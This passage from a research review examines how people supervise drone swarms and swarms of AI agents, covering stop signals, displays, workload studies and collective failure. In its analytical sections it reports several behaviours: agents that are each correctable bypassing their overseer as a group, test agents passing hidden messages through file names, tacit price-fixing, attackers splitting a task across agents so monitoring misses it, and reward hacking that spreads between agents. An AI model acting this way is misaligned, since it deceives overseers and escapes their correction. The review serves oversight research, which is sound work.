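A limit also works only if the members apply it correctly. In a June 2026 trial of Swarm Forge, a Pentagon competition for autonomous drone swarms, the drones had to distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones. Some proposed attacking white civilian pickup trucks parked outside the set operating area, according to an official cited in InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian account of an August Bloomberg report. Human commanders rejected the targets. The official thought the drones had fallen back on earlier training to recognise white pickups in a desert.

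In that trial, neither the boundary nor the restriction to military vehicles stopped the drones from proposing the trucks, so only the need for the commanders' approval prevented an attack. This safeguard would weaken if a large swarm proposed hundreds of targets, for the reasons given in the previous section.

### One button and five aim points

The same report describes a demonstration by Auterion, a drone software company. On a farm in Maryland, an operator launched five small quadcopters, which flew in a V formation towards a working British tank from the Cold War. The operator enlarged the image from the lead drone's camera on a handheld screen, marked five separate patches of the tank, then lifted a red safety cover and pressed one button.

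From that point the drones controlled themselves. Each locked on to its own patch and would have followed the tank if it had moved. They flew 200 metres and hit the tank's side one after another, carrying chalk instead of explosives.

The operator had made an individual choice for every drone before pressing the single button, so this was not swarm-level supervision. Marking five aim points takes a few moments, but marking 500 would take far too long. With that many drones, the operator would probably have to mark only the tank, or a group of tanks, and let the software choose the points, and so would decide much less before pressing the same button.

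The operator also had little time to call off the strike. At 20 metres per second, for example, drones would cover the 200 metres in ten seconds. An abort order would have to reach all five within that time, and their software would have to be able to carry it out during the final approach. According to InternetUA, Auterion's chief executive said that a human commander currently always checks a target found by the AI before allowing a strike, but that the technology can already carry out the whole process without one.

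### Stopping the swarm

Stopping sixty drones is harder than stopping one, because the order has to reach them all. Suppose each drone has a 1% chance of missing a broadcast, independently of the others. The chance that all sixty receive it is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%. In a swarm of a thousand, an average of ten drones would miss the order.

Repeating the order helps if drones miss broadcasts at random. Each drone would then have only a one-in-a-million chance of missing all three broadcasts. But a drone behind a tower block may miss every broadcast for the same reason. Kolling and colleagues are particularly concerned that a swarm may split into disconnected groups, and point out that the robots' movements change which of them can communicate with each other. An order to turn can therefore put some drones out of range of the order to stop. Some robots are out of contact by design, such as underwater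 gliders that surface only briefly to use a satellite link.

One solution is to replace the stop order with a permission that expires. The supervisor's station might renew the permission every 20 seconds, and any drone that heard nothing for a minute would end its search. A drone that lost contact behind a tower block would therefore stop. Crandall and colleagues similarly made their beacons expire so that a distracted or absent operator could not leave the robots stuck.

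The drawback is that anyone who jams the signal can end the mission. The Chinese engineers mentioned in the first section, whose drones can reportedly complete a mission with no signal, appear to have made the opposite choice, which would leave them unable to recall the drones during jamming. A designer has to decide which failure would be worse, and the answer may differ between a search for flood victims and an armed attack.

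Drones also need to obey stop signals more reliably than ordinary guidance. In Ashcraft and colleagues' experiment, each robot had a 20% chance of ignoring a beacon, which helped the swarm keep exploring. If a stop order worked the same way, about twelve of the sixty drones would carry on. But an attacker could exploit a signal that every drone always obeys, so the drones have to check who sent it.

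The supervisor must also decide what "stop" means. A quadcopter falls if it switches off its motors and uses up its battery if it hovers. If all sixty drones return to a single landing pad and each occupies it for 20 seconds, landing them all takes 20 minutes. With ten minutes of battery left, only half would land safely. Several landing sites and a staggered return would help, but someone has to plan them before launch.

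Halting a software agent immediately can leave a change half finished. For example, an agent that stops after copying a company's payroll records, but before correcting the links to them, may leave the payroll system unusable. A safer stop would let each agent finish or undo its current step but not start another. That takes time, so a supervisor who suspects a serious attack may still prefer an immediate halt and accept the damage.

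### When correctable agents form an uncorrectable group

These methods assume that members stop once the order reaches them. An AI agent that weighs the consequences might instead act before anyone can stop it. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows mathematically that agents that would each defer to a person when alone may not do so as a group. This is an example of non-composition, in which a group lacks a property that each of its members has.

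They begin with one agent, which can act immediately, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. The agent does not know the true value u of its action, but treats it as normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The person knows u but makes mistakes, and approves the action with probability

e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1),

where a larger β means more mistakes. The agent is correctable, or "corrigible" in the paper's terms, if waiting has at least as high an expected value as acting or switching off. Agrawal and colleagues prove that this is so exactly when

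|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β).

An agent gains from having a person check its action when it is uncertain, but when it is confident, it expects the person's mistakes to outweigh the benefit of the check.

Suppose two agents each control an advertising campaign under one marketing manager. If both campaigns run, they share the budget 40/60, and the joint value is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with σ = 1 and β = 1. The threshold is then 0.5, so each agent would wait if it were alone. The table below shows their expected values when both are present, with agent 1's first. It omits scrapping a campaign, which is always worse here.

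| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

If both agents wait, agent 1 can raise its expected value from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching instead. Agent 2 then does better by launching too, with an expected value of 0.10 rather than 0.03. Neither can now gain by changing its choice alone, so launching together is a Nash equilibrium, and the game has no other. Both agents therefore bypass the manager, even though each would expect more if both waited. By waiting, each agent would risk the manager running only the other's campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money.

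By the paper's formulas, launching together is an equilibrium whenever each agent values its own campaign above 0.3 and the other's below −0.3, so the result does not depend on the figure of 0.48 being close to the threshold.

The result depends on other assumptions. Two agents choose at the same time and cannot communicate. They receive the same actual payoff and know each other's beliefs, which stay fixed. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that communication or taking turns could make the problem better or worse. They did not run any experiments with real AI agents.

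Agents that are correctable alone remain correctable together, however many there are, if the total value of their actions is the sum of the individual values. Drones searching separate blocks might come close to meeting this condition. It fails when two drones search the same roof, because the second adds little, or when agents make changes to a shared program that can conflict. Agrawal and colleagues show that adding even a small constant to the sum can make a correctable agent stop waiting, and they describe the failure as "the norm" across the other kinds of combination they checked.

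The model's most important assumption for a supervisor is that an agent can override the off switch. The model therefore concerns what agents have reason to do and does not show that a group is physically impossible to stop. If the agents cannot launch a campaign without a password that only the manager holds, their preference for acting early makes no difference.

That kind of control can also fail in practice. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how OpenAI agents under test used file names in a compromised internal system as a hidden message board while attacking another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had deliberately turned off its monitoring for these tests. It cleared the board without noticing what it was, and the agents eventually set it up again. Removing that one channel had interrupted their coordination but left the agents running. To stop such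 a swarm, people would have to withdraw the agents' access or shut down the computers they run on, which requires knowing where every agent is running.

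## How well do people supervise swarms in experiments and field trials?

Few researchers have put one person in charge of a large swarm and measured the result. One chance came in November 2021, when DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final exercise of its OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) program in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answered "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, but they measured how hard the supervisors were working, not how good their decisions were.

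### A hundred robots in a mock town

The swarm of small ground robots and quadcopters had to find a "high-value target" in the town and secure it. Printed codes, similar to QR codes, stood for everything the vehicles might find, including civilians, enemy fighters, explosive devices and pieces of intelligence. Vehicles first scanned the buildings for codes, and the supervisor used what they found to locate the target and send vehicles to secure it. Some of the codes had a radio beacon that could "neutralise" a nearby vehicle, which then had to abandon its task until a simulated medic revived it.

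The supervisor could not see the swarm directly and worked in a virtual-reality headset. The headset showed a three-dimensional model of the town, which the supervisor could rotate and resize. Vehicles working on the same task appeared in the same colour, and the supervisor could select them as a group. Pointing at a single vehicle brought up its battery level, equipment and current task. Panels on either side listed the tasks in progress and the hazards found so far.

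Most orders were "tactics", such as surveying a building or cordoning off an area. The supervisor could assign a tactic to specific vehicles or a labelled group, or let the software pick nearby vehicles with suitable equipment. Each vehicle then planned its own route. The team also planned each mission beforehand, and the supervisor could start several of the planned tactics with a single signal. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams compares the supervisor to a quarterback in American football, who picks a play and makes minor adjustments to it.

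One supervisor gave the swarm its orders but had a good deal of help running the operation. Safety spotters watched the vehicles, and other staff swapped drone batteries, which lasted only 10 to 20 minutes. Another team member told the supervisor which plan or tactic to issue.

The figure of 100 includes simulated vehicles and covers a whole shift. On 16 November, when DARPA's guests came to watch, the team had 91 real vehicles and later added 30 simulated ones, which the supervisor commanded in the same way. The supervisor used 103 different vehicles over the two-hour shift, so at least 12 must have been simulated. We can't tell from this total how many were moving at any one moment. Two days later the team set out 140 real vehicles, but two supervisors shared them.

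### What overloaded the supervisors

Sensors recorded each supervisor's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, as well as the noise in the room. Software used these readings to estimate the supervisor's overall workload every five seconds on a scale from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counted as overload. Of the 12,181 usable estimates from twelve shifts, 377 (3.1%) reached that level, which is about half an hour of overload in 17 hours. Adams and colleagues give the percentage as 3.2%.

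More than half of the overload occurred on two days. On 16 November, the team tried to launch every vehicle at once for the visitors, and many blocked one another's paths. Supervisors normally waited for the vehicles to clear these blockages themselves, which is sensible if a swarm has neglect benevolence, meaning that it can perform better when the operator waits before intervening. With the visitors watching, the supervisor intervened early and issued extra tactics. Overload accounted for 16% of the estimates while the visitors were there and 5% afterwards.

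The longest period of overload that day lasted three minutes and 35 seconds and came after the visitors had left. The supervisor was trying to work out how many vehicles were still active, how many were out of action and how many needed new batteries. The display evidently did not make it easy to answer these simple questions about the state of the group.

The longest period of overload in the exercise lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. It came the next day, when the swarm had only 30 simulated vehicles. The radio network had been failing, and the supervisor was composing orders that the system did not carry out properly. Swarm size alone therefore does not explain the overload.

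Both supervisors later said that selecting vehicles one by one added to their workload. One felt overloaded when he or she could not trust the software to choose vehicles automatically. In an early shift, the software had mixed real and simulated drones, so the supervisor had to pick out the simulated ones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger staff in the launch area. The same supervisor described giving orders as "flying blind" when the vehicles' reported positions were at least 30 seconds old.

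These accounts support directing the group as a whole, because supervisors struggled when they had to go back to handling individual members. They also show how much such supervision depends on reliable software and an up-to-date picture. When a second supervisor joined and the two divided the town between them, one felt less loaded, but the other felt more loaded, partly because it was hard to tell whose orders had caused something near the boundary.

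The 3% estimate is less precise than it looks. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the team estimated visual workload using a model of a person supervising a single aircraft. One supervisor thought vision contributed most to the workload, so the estimates may miss much of what makes a swarm hard to watch. The noise meter also failed often, and the team filled the gaps with random values around the average.

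Stress may have raised the software's estimates. It increases the heart rate, which the software seems to have wrongly counted as physical effort. The estimates averaged 47 out of 100, while the supervisors' own ratings, collected about every ten minutes, averaged 33.

All of these data come from two people who had helped develop the system since 2017 and who each used its display for three to eight hours a week. Their results show what experts can do with a system they know well, but not how a newly trained soldier or firefighter would manage. The printed codes also made the work easier, because once a camera had read a code, the software looked up exactly what it represented. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that recognising real objects would bring more errors and could increase the supervisor's workload.

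### Spotting one missing drone

Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested how well people keep track of individual swarm members. Their 34 participants watched seven-second clips online of simulated drones in four colours flying across a map. One drone vanished between two and four seconds into each clip. At the end, participants named its colour and rated their mental workload from 1 to 7.

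The studies examined what happens when a swarm grows or shrinks, as it does when drones join or fail. In the first study, 16 people saw swarms of 4 to 20 drones, and the number changed by no more than two from one clip to the next. In the second, 18 people saw swarms of 8 to 24, and the number could change by up to 16.

After a small decrease in the number of drones, people tended to find a swarm as demanding as when its size had not changed, or more demanding. After a small increase, they tended to find it equally demanding or less so. Twelve drones, for example, would feel more demanding after a clip with fourteen than after a clip with ten. These small changes had little effect on accuracy. When the number changed by eight or more, the differences in workload faded, but accuracy fell after increases and rose after decreases.

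Hunt and colleagues conclude that workload lingers after a harder clip, but that a large change shocks people and ends this effect. They suggest that designers add drones gradually and consider removing them in larger steps. But the evidence for a shock is weak. They originally hypothesized that larger jumps would move workload further from its level in an unchanged swarm, but the measured differences shrank as the jumps grew. A simpler explanation for the results for small changes may be that people base each rating partly on the one before. Hunt and colleagues call the first study's results modest and report no significance tests.

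This task measures whether people can track individual members, not whether they can command a group. Participants set no goal, gave no orders and had no mission to complete. The missing drone's colour made no difference to where the flock was going. Hunt and colleagues point out that software could often detect a real failure automatically. Even if accuracy collapsed at 20 drones, a person might still be able to direct a swarm of 200 by giving it an area to search.

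The task resembles one part of a supervisor's job, noticing that one member of the swarm has gone wrong when no alarm has sounded. But a real supervisor would also be running the mission, and a faulty drone would probably not disappear from the screen.

### Showing the group instead of its members

A display could leave out individual members if tracking them is hard and often unnecessary. *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020), from Adams's research group, compared such a display with one that showed every member. Each participant supervised four groups of 200 simulated drones. Like a bee colony looking for a new nest, each group had to find the best site within 500 metres and move there, then do the same again.

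The first display showed all 800 drones as coloured marks on a map. The second showed each group as a rectangle with four parts, one each for members that were still exploring, favouring a site, committed to a site or moving to it. Each part became brighter as the number of members in that state rose. In both displays, people could open windows with the exact numbers.

Participants gave orders only to groups. For example, an order to investigate a site made 5% of a group's members start supporting that site, but the participant did not choose which ones. In one version of the software, a group could choose a site without help, while in the other the participant had to make the final choice.

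About once a minute, the experimenters asked a question about what was happening. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers, with 28 people using each display.

| Type of question | Example | Group can decide: members shown | Group can decide: summary shown | Person must decide: members shown | Person must decide: summary shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Which groups are investigating site 3? | 59% | 92% | 80% | 94% |
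| Understanding | Which group has majority support for site 7? | 72% | 88% | 65% | 91% |
| Predicting | Will support for site 1 decrease? | 65% | 90% | 52% | 77% |

People who saw the summary understood the state of the groups much better than people who saw every member, and they could predict it better too. They also chose slightly better sites, averaging about 92 compared with about 90, on a scale where available sites ranged from 67 to 100. This difference was statistically significant only when the participant had to make the final choice. The improvement may have been small because the groups were already good at finding sites.

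The summary also seemed to take less effort to use. People who were better at imagining rotated objects answered slightly more questions correctly with the display of members, but this ability made no measurable difference with the summary. Participants also rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about mental and physical demands, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. When they had to make the final choice, their average rating was 51 out of 100 with the summary and 60 with the members. The difference was smaller, and not significant, when the groups could decide for themselves.

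The people who used the two displays took part in separate experiments at different universities, which weakens the comparison. The windows with exact numbers may also explain some of the summary's success, because people using the summary kept them open for longer and more than half of the questions depended on information in them.

All the example questions are about whole groups, so they could not test what a supervisor loses when the display leaves out individual members. Hunt and colleagues cite earlier work in which operators still wanted access to individual robots, for example to diagnose faults. The OFFSET display showed groups by colour and also let operators see details of each vehicle.

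### Steering through a helper or a virtual fluid

Two studies from November 2026 tested ways of steering a group without controlling its members directly. *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (Yadav, Jörg and Jain, 2026) concerns groups that cannot be commanded, such as birds near an airport. A shepherd solves the same problem with sheep by commanding a dog.

In virtual reality, 24 participants used a simulated robot dog to drive 25 simulated animals into a pen. The animals followed flocking rules like those in the first section and also moved away from the dog. Participants steered the dog with a joystick in one condition and, in the other, pressed buttons to make it circle left or right, drive the flock forward or stop.

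For the "drive" command, the software had to work out where the dog should stand. Let C be the centre of the flock, R the distance from there to the furthest point on its outline, d a safety margin, and u an arrow of length one pointing from the flock towards the pen. The dog then heads for the point

P = C − (R + d)u,

which lies directly behind the flock as seen from the pen. If the flock extends 10 metres from its centre and the margin is 3 metres, the dog stands 13 metres behind the centre. The software updates this point as the flock moves and changes shape.

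In 90 seconds, participants penned about 20 animals on average with the buttons and about 10 with the joystick. Their workload averaged 9.66 with the buttons and 11.87 with the joystick on the NASA questionnaire's 21-point scale. The buttons helped whether the flock kept together tightly or loosely. Even so, 10 of the 24 participants preferred the joystick, and 14 wanted a combination of the two so they could take over when the dog circled too tightly or the flock split.

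Yadav and colleagues treated the flock as one shape, so a single stray animal could shift the calculated centre and send the dog to the wrong place. To prevent this, they made the software ignore groups of fewer than three. This keeps the dog near the main flock, but anyone who relied on the same calculation to find strays would miss them.

The other study, *Fluidic Body* (Eguchi, Yoshida and colleagues, 2026), let people change how a swarm behaves while it moves. The robots act like particles of a liquid and fill an area that the person's hand marks out. An open hand makes the liquid runny, so the robots flow around obstacles, and a closed hand makes it stiff, so they can push things.

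Part of this works through a viscosity force, which in simplified form is

fᵢ = μ Σ wᵢⱼ(vⱼ − vᵢ),

where vᵢ and vⱼ are the velocities of robot i and its neighbour j, and the weight wᵢⱼ depends on the distance between them. The force makes each robot match its neighbours' motion, and a larger μ makes it do so more strongly. The stiff setting used a μ 30 times as large as the runny one and also packed the robots more closely.

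Neither setting was best for everything. Eguchi and colleagues first ran 50 trials of each with no person involved, and compared the two settings with a standard method for avoiding collisions. The table shows the number of successful trials.

| Method | Get all robots past obstacles | Push an object to a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Runny | 49 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| Stiff | 35 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Standard method | 8 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

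They then asked 17 people to steer 16 simulated robots in virtual reality. In the comparison condition, each robot followed one joint of the person's hand and used the standard method to avoid collisions. When people only had to pass obstacles or only had to push an object, the two conditions did not differ significantly in success or workload. When people had to push an object out of the way and then bring every robot through the gap, all 17 succeeded with the fluid, but only 8 with the standard method. Average workload on this task was 30 out of 100 with the fluid and 63 with the standard method.

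These results help fill the gap that Kolling and colleagues found in research on adjusting a swarm's parameters during a mission. Switching behaviours probably explains much of the improvement, because the difference appeared in the one task that needed both behaviours. But the conditions also differed in how the hand controlled the robots, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of switching. In a separate demonstration, 88 people steered physical robots and mostly agreed that their hand movements were driving the swarm. This suggests the method feels natural outside a simulation, but it doesn't show that the method produces better results there.

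Both studies support letting people command a group by specifying its shape or behaviour. However, the groups were small, participants could see every robot and knew what each was supposed to do, and the robots made no hidden decisions that could have been wrong.

### Supervising software agents

The evidence is much thinner for agent swarms. A search found no controlled experiments in which one person supervised dozens of software agents, though one may exist. The closest study, *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026), involved two or three agents per person. Sixteen developers worked on two small software projects, each with six tasks and a 20-minute limit. They had their usual kind of coding tools for one project, and for the other they also had a planning tool, a log of what each agent had done, and a dashboard that showed which agents needed attention.

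With the extra tools, the developers ran an average of 3.3 agents at their busiest moment, compared with 2.3 without them. They completed 63% more tasks per minute, and 14 of the 16 finished all six tasks, compared with 8 without the tools. But they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting agents. The experiment also left out code review, so it provides little evidence about whether they would have noticed bad work.

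Interviews with 14 experienced developers gave similar numbers for everyday practice. Most ran two to four agents at a time, and none normally ran more than eight, though one also described giving small, separate problems to 20 agents in the cloud. These figures are far below the hundreds of members in some simulated swarms, but the developers had chosen to follow each agent's work, so they reflect fan-out more than the limits of swarm-level supervision.

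Studies of single agents give a better idea of how often people notice mistakes. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage by their coding agent. Even when a monitor showed an explicit warning, 56% accepted the malicious code. Most of those who missed the sabotage had barely reviewed the code.

Unintentional mistakes can be just as hard to notice. In an experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people worked with a coding agent whose program was sometimes correct and sometimes defective. Some defects made the automatic checks fail, while others were silent, meaning the program still passed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports, from what appears to be the same experiment, that the 36 participants were confident even while they missed the silent defects, because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence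 that would expose the particular fault.

Supervisors of an agent swarm could make the same mistake on a larger scale. If 300 agents report that all their tests passed, the report is reassuring, but it gives the supervisor no evidence about faults the tests do not cover.

### What "one person can supervise 100 robots" means

In the OFFSET exercise, an expert with a support team could launch prepared plans, send groups of vehicles to new tasks and complete missions, and was not overloaded most of the time. This is an achievement, since nobody could have driven that many vehicles by hand. It also suggests that better automation and displays could let more people supervise large swarms.

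A supervisor can complete a mission without noticing a wrong decision inside the group. For example, 100 drones might search a town for survivors, three of them with a fault that makes them mark occupied houses as empty. The other 97 find many people, the map fills up and the search finishes on time. By most measures the supervisor has done well, but the people in the wrongly marked houses have not been found.

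The OFFSET evaluation did not test for errors like these, but one incident suggests that a supervisor could miss even obvious trouble. On 17 November, drones began falling in strong wind soon after launch, while the display was receiving no updates from the vehicles. Team members urged the supervisor to call the drones back, but the supervisor could not send the orders until the updates returned, about six minutes after launch. Without the rest of the team, the supervisor might not have known anything was wrong.

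The commanders in the Swarm Forge trial rejected the drones' wrong targets, but the drones had prompted them for approval. They did not have to find a wrong decision among many that the swarm had already carried out.

In a direct test, researchers would give a supervisor a full mission and secretly make a few members of the swarm decide wrongly. They could then measure how many of these decisions the supervisor noticed, how long it took, and how many correct decisions the supervisor overruled. Anthropic did something similar with one agent per person in its test of permission requests, which most testers failed. None of the swarm experiments described here included such a test, so they don't show whether a person supervising 100 robots would do better or worse.

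## What does watching the group reveal that watching each member does not?

Suppose the supervisor of the sixty search drones inspects them one at a time and finds that each has a charged battery, a working camera and a safe distance from its neighbours. These checks would not show that the swarm has split in two and left the streets in between unsearched. To see this, the supervisor has to compare the drones with one another, either on a map of them all or with a group statistic, a number that summarises all members.

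### Measuring a group

The most basic statistics for a physical swarm are its average position and its spread around that point. *Active Matter Flocking via Predictive Alignment* (2025) measures spread as the square root of the members' average squared distance from the centre. Density is the number of members divided by the area they cover.

To count subgroups, software links any two members that are closer together than some chosen distance, such as the range at which they react to each other. Members belong to the same subgroup if a chain of links connects them. The count alone can mislead, because it is two both when a swarm of sixty has lost one straggler and when it has split in half. *Phases and homogeneous ordered states in alignment-based self-propelled particle models* (2021) uses a clustering measure that distinguishes these cases:

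Γ = √(Σ Nₖ²) / N,

where Nₖ is the number of members in subgroup k and N is the total. Γ is 1 for an unbroken swarm, 0.98 with one straggler and 0.71 for two halves of thirty.

Another statistic describes how far the members' headings agree. Let uᵢ be an arrow of length one pointing the way member i is heading. The alignment of the swarm, which physicists call polarization, is

P = (1/N) ‖Σ uᵢ‖,

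the length of the sum of the arrows divided by the number of members. If four drones all fly north, their arrows add up to a length of 4, so P = 1. If three fly north and one flies south, the southward arrow cancels one of the others, which leaves a length of 2 and P = 0.5. With two flying each way, P = 0. A single drone always has P = 1, whichever way it flies, so inspecting drones separately can never reveal a low P.

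The measure, P, goes back to a 1995 model by Vicsek and colleagues, which *Interplay of sync and swarm* (2025) reviews. Each simulated particle took the average direction of those nearby, with some random error, and P showed when ordered motion gave way to disorder. P alone does not identify a pattern, because it is close to 1 both for a flock flying straight and for a flock turning together in a circle. *Delay Induced Swarm Pattern Bifurcations in Mixed Reality Experiments* (2020) distinguished the two by the acceleration of the group's centre, which is low in straight flight and high in a circle.

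Agent swarms have no headings, so they need other statistics. If the members are choosing between options a and b, one measure is the balance of opinion,

m = (Nₐ − N_b) / N,

which De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, used to follow groups of language models. With 40 of 50 agents for a and 10 for b, m = 0.6. A supervisor can also count the messages between agents, the tasks they finish per hour, or the share of agents that show some behaviour, such as cheating.

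### The same program in a larger swarm

In *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms*, Verdoucq, Trendafilov and colleagues (2025) flew ten drones outdoors. Each drone reacted to two influential neighbours, and two settings controlled how strongly it aligned with them and how strongly it moved towards them. The drones milled about in a loose group when alignment was weak and flew together like a school of fish when it was strong.

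In simulations, P fluctuated most near the boundary between these two patterns. Physics suggests that a group that fluctuates strongly when left alone also reacts strongly to a disturbance. Large swings in P could warn a supervisor that a small push may have a large effect. Verdoucq and colleagues also see this sensitivity as useful for escaping threats. When another drone intruded, the swarm turned together, spread out and regained its alignment within seconds. The outdoor measurements were noisier than the simulated ones and one setting did not follow the trend, so they locate the boundary only roughly.

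When the simulated swarm doubled from ten drones to twenty, it needed about twice the alignment strength to fly together. An engineer who had tested a setting on ten drones could therefore get a disordered swarm from twenty, even though every drone ran the same program.

### What a person perceives in a swarm

In *Two Invariants of Human-Swarm Interaction*, Brown, Goodrich and colleagues (2016) proposed two principles that they expect to hold for many kinds of swarm. The first is that the collective state, such as a flock or a rotating ring, is the "fundamental percept", meaning that a person basically perceives the pattern rather than a hundred separate headings. These patterns are attractors, which the swarm returns to after a small disturbance, so a supervisor can leave a flock alone for a while and expect it to keep flocking.

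The second principle is a trade-off between span, the number of members a person observes or influences, and persistence, how long they do so. In one example, watching 20% of a swarm for two time steps was enough to tell a flock from a ring, and so was watching 2% for twenty time steps. If all members follow the same rules, a small sample can reveal the state of the whole group.

In an experiment, 33 people each steered four simulated flocks of 100 members towards headings that changed. They could see only one flock at a time, and at most 20 of its members. Brown and colleagues applied the fan-out formula to flocks instead of robots and added the time a person needs to observe a flock. The formula predicted that people would manage four flocks in the easiest condition and one in the hardest. On average, they kept 2.9 flocks close to the right heading for at least half of the time in the easiest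 condition, and 0.5 in the hardest. Both results were below the predictions, but 2.9 flocks is almost 300 members.

This is weaker evidence for the first principle than it may seem. People who perceive the swarm's collective state should be able to recognise and steer it, but steering it successfully does not prove that they perceive it. Brown and colleagues call their evidence "mostly indirect" for this reason. Their software also drew a line showing each flock's estimated heading, so participants did not have to work it out from the moving members.

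The principle is harder to apply to an agent swarm, which has no visible shape. Its supervisor sees whatever pattern a designer has chosen to display. If the display shows tasks finished per hour, a busy swarm may seem to be working well even while its members are copying one another's mistakes.

### Why sound members can form a failing group

Some properties carry over from members to the group. If no drone flies above 100 metres, no part of the swarm does. But many properties people care about depend on the total of the members' actions, or on how one action changes the effect of another. In those cases, the group can lack a property that every member has. This non-composition occurred when two advertising agents, each correctable alone, bypassed their manager together.

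In a test of one member, the tester decides what the member sees and what else is happening at the time. In a swarm, the other members' actions change both what each member sees and what its own actions lead to. The test shows how a member behaves under the conditions the tester chose, but not under those that hundreds of members create for one another. It also does not show whether individually acceptable actions add up to an acceptable result.

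Congestion is the simplest case. Suppose a server can handle 1,000 requests per second and each agent may send up to 30. The server can handle thirty agents, which send at most 900 requests per second in total. But forty agents can overload it by sending 1,200, even though each one obeys its limit. Roads jam in a similar way when there are enough cars, even if every driver keeps a safe distance.

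Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents started programs that requested a place 30 times per second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. A stricter limit on each agent's requests might have prevented this, but the right limit depends on how many agents there are, which nobody can learn by examining a single agent.

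In another experiment, Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product. Each paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and a person reading the messages could have caught them. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

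The second result is tacit price-fixing, in which sellers keep prices up without any agreement. One agent's record would show it checking public prices and choosing a profitable one, as an honest seller might. The pattern appears only when a supervisor compares the sellers. Matching prices alone would not prove it, because strong competition between sellers with equal costs would also produce equal prices. The supervisor would also have to check whether the shared price stayed well above cost.

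People can also deliberately split a harmful operation into tasks that look harmless on their own. Anderson recounts how a hacking group, GTG-1002, did this with Anthropic's Claude models, dividing an espionage campaign among separate agents. Anthropic's monitoring failed to detect the attack from the individual tasks.

### Cascades and conformity

In a cascade, one member's action leads others to do the same, and they influence more members in turn. Suppose an agent that sees a wrong answer copies it a quarter of the time. A tester who shows each agent one wrong answer would find that it usually resists. But if six others see every agent's answers, the first mistake leads to an average of 1.5 more, those lead to 2.25 more, and the mistake spreads until most of the swarm has seen it. If the same agents are connected so that only two others see each answer, the first mistake leads to an average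 of 0.5 more and the cascade soon dies out.

Members can also trap one another in a position that few of them would choose otherwise. De Marzo and colleagues simulated groups of language models choosing between two opinions. At each step, one agent saw what all the others supported and made its choice again. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the chance of choosing a was close to

½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))],

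where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly an agent follows the majority, and h measures its own bias towards a.

With β = 2 and a weak bias of h = 0.1, an agent in an evenly split group chooses a 60% of the time. If only 10% of the group supports a, then m = −0.8 and the chance falls to 6%. Since 6% is less than 10%, support for a shrinks further and the group stays on b. With a stronger bias of h = 0.4, an agent chooses a 83% of the time in an even split and 17% of the time when only 10% support it. Since 17% is more than 10%, support for a grows and the group switches to a. Both kinds of agent favour a in an even split, so both would pass a test of that preference.

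In one run, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that never changed their opinion to a group of 50. The group switched sides and did not switch back after the 35 had left, even though no agent remembered them. Not every group was vulnerable, since agents built on Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, came to favour renewable energy over fossil fuels even when a large majority started on the other side. In the paper, "misaligned" means only that a group holds the opposite opinion to the one it reaches from an even split, and that opinion may be harmless.

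According to *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), interaction between language models can amplify a bias, create a new one or override the models' own preferences, and these effects do not change steadily as the group grows. So a trial with ten agents may be a poor guide to a swarm of a thousand, as it was with the alignment setting for drones.

### How cheating spread among agents

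The most detailed evidence of a cascade in agent swarms comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026). Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 experiments with six commercial models, registering the design and predictions in advance. The experiments used 20,111 agents, a total that counts each agent once for every round it took part in.

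Each agent had to solve a programming problem. One of the tests was faulty, so correct code always failed it. Agents had instructions not to get round the tests and to report any task they could not complete. A cheating agent made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that recognised the test's input and returned the answer the test required.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a file of their teammates' earlier work, marked as accepted or rejected. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The teams' instructions also included a sentence stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to single agents, 30 of 68 cheated without seeing anyone else's code, so the sentence explains part of the difference between teams and agents working alone.

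Vaid built twelve networks of 256 agents to see whether one agent's cheating could spread through a large swarm. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, but not whether the system had accepted it. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

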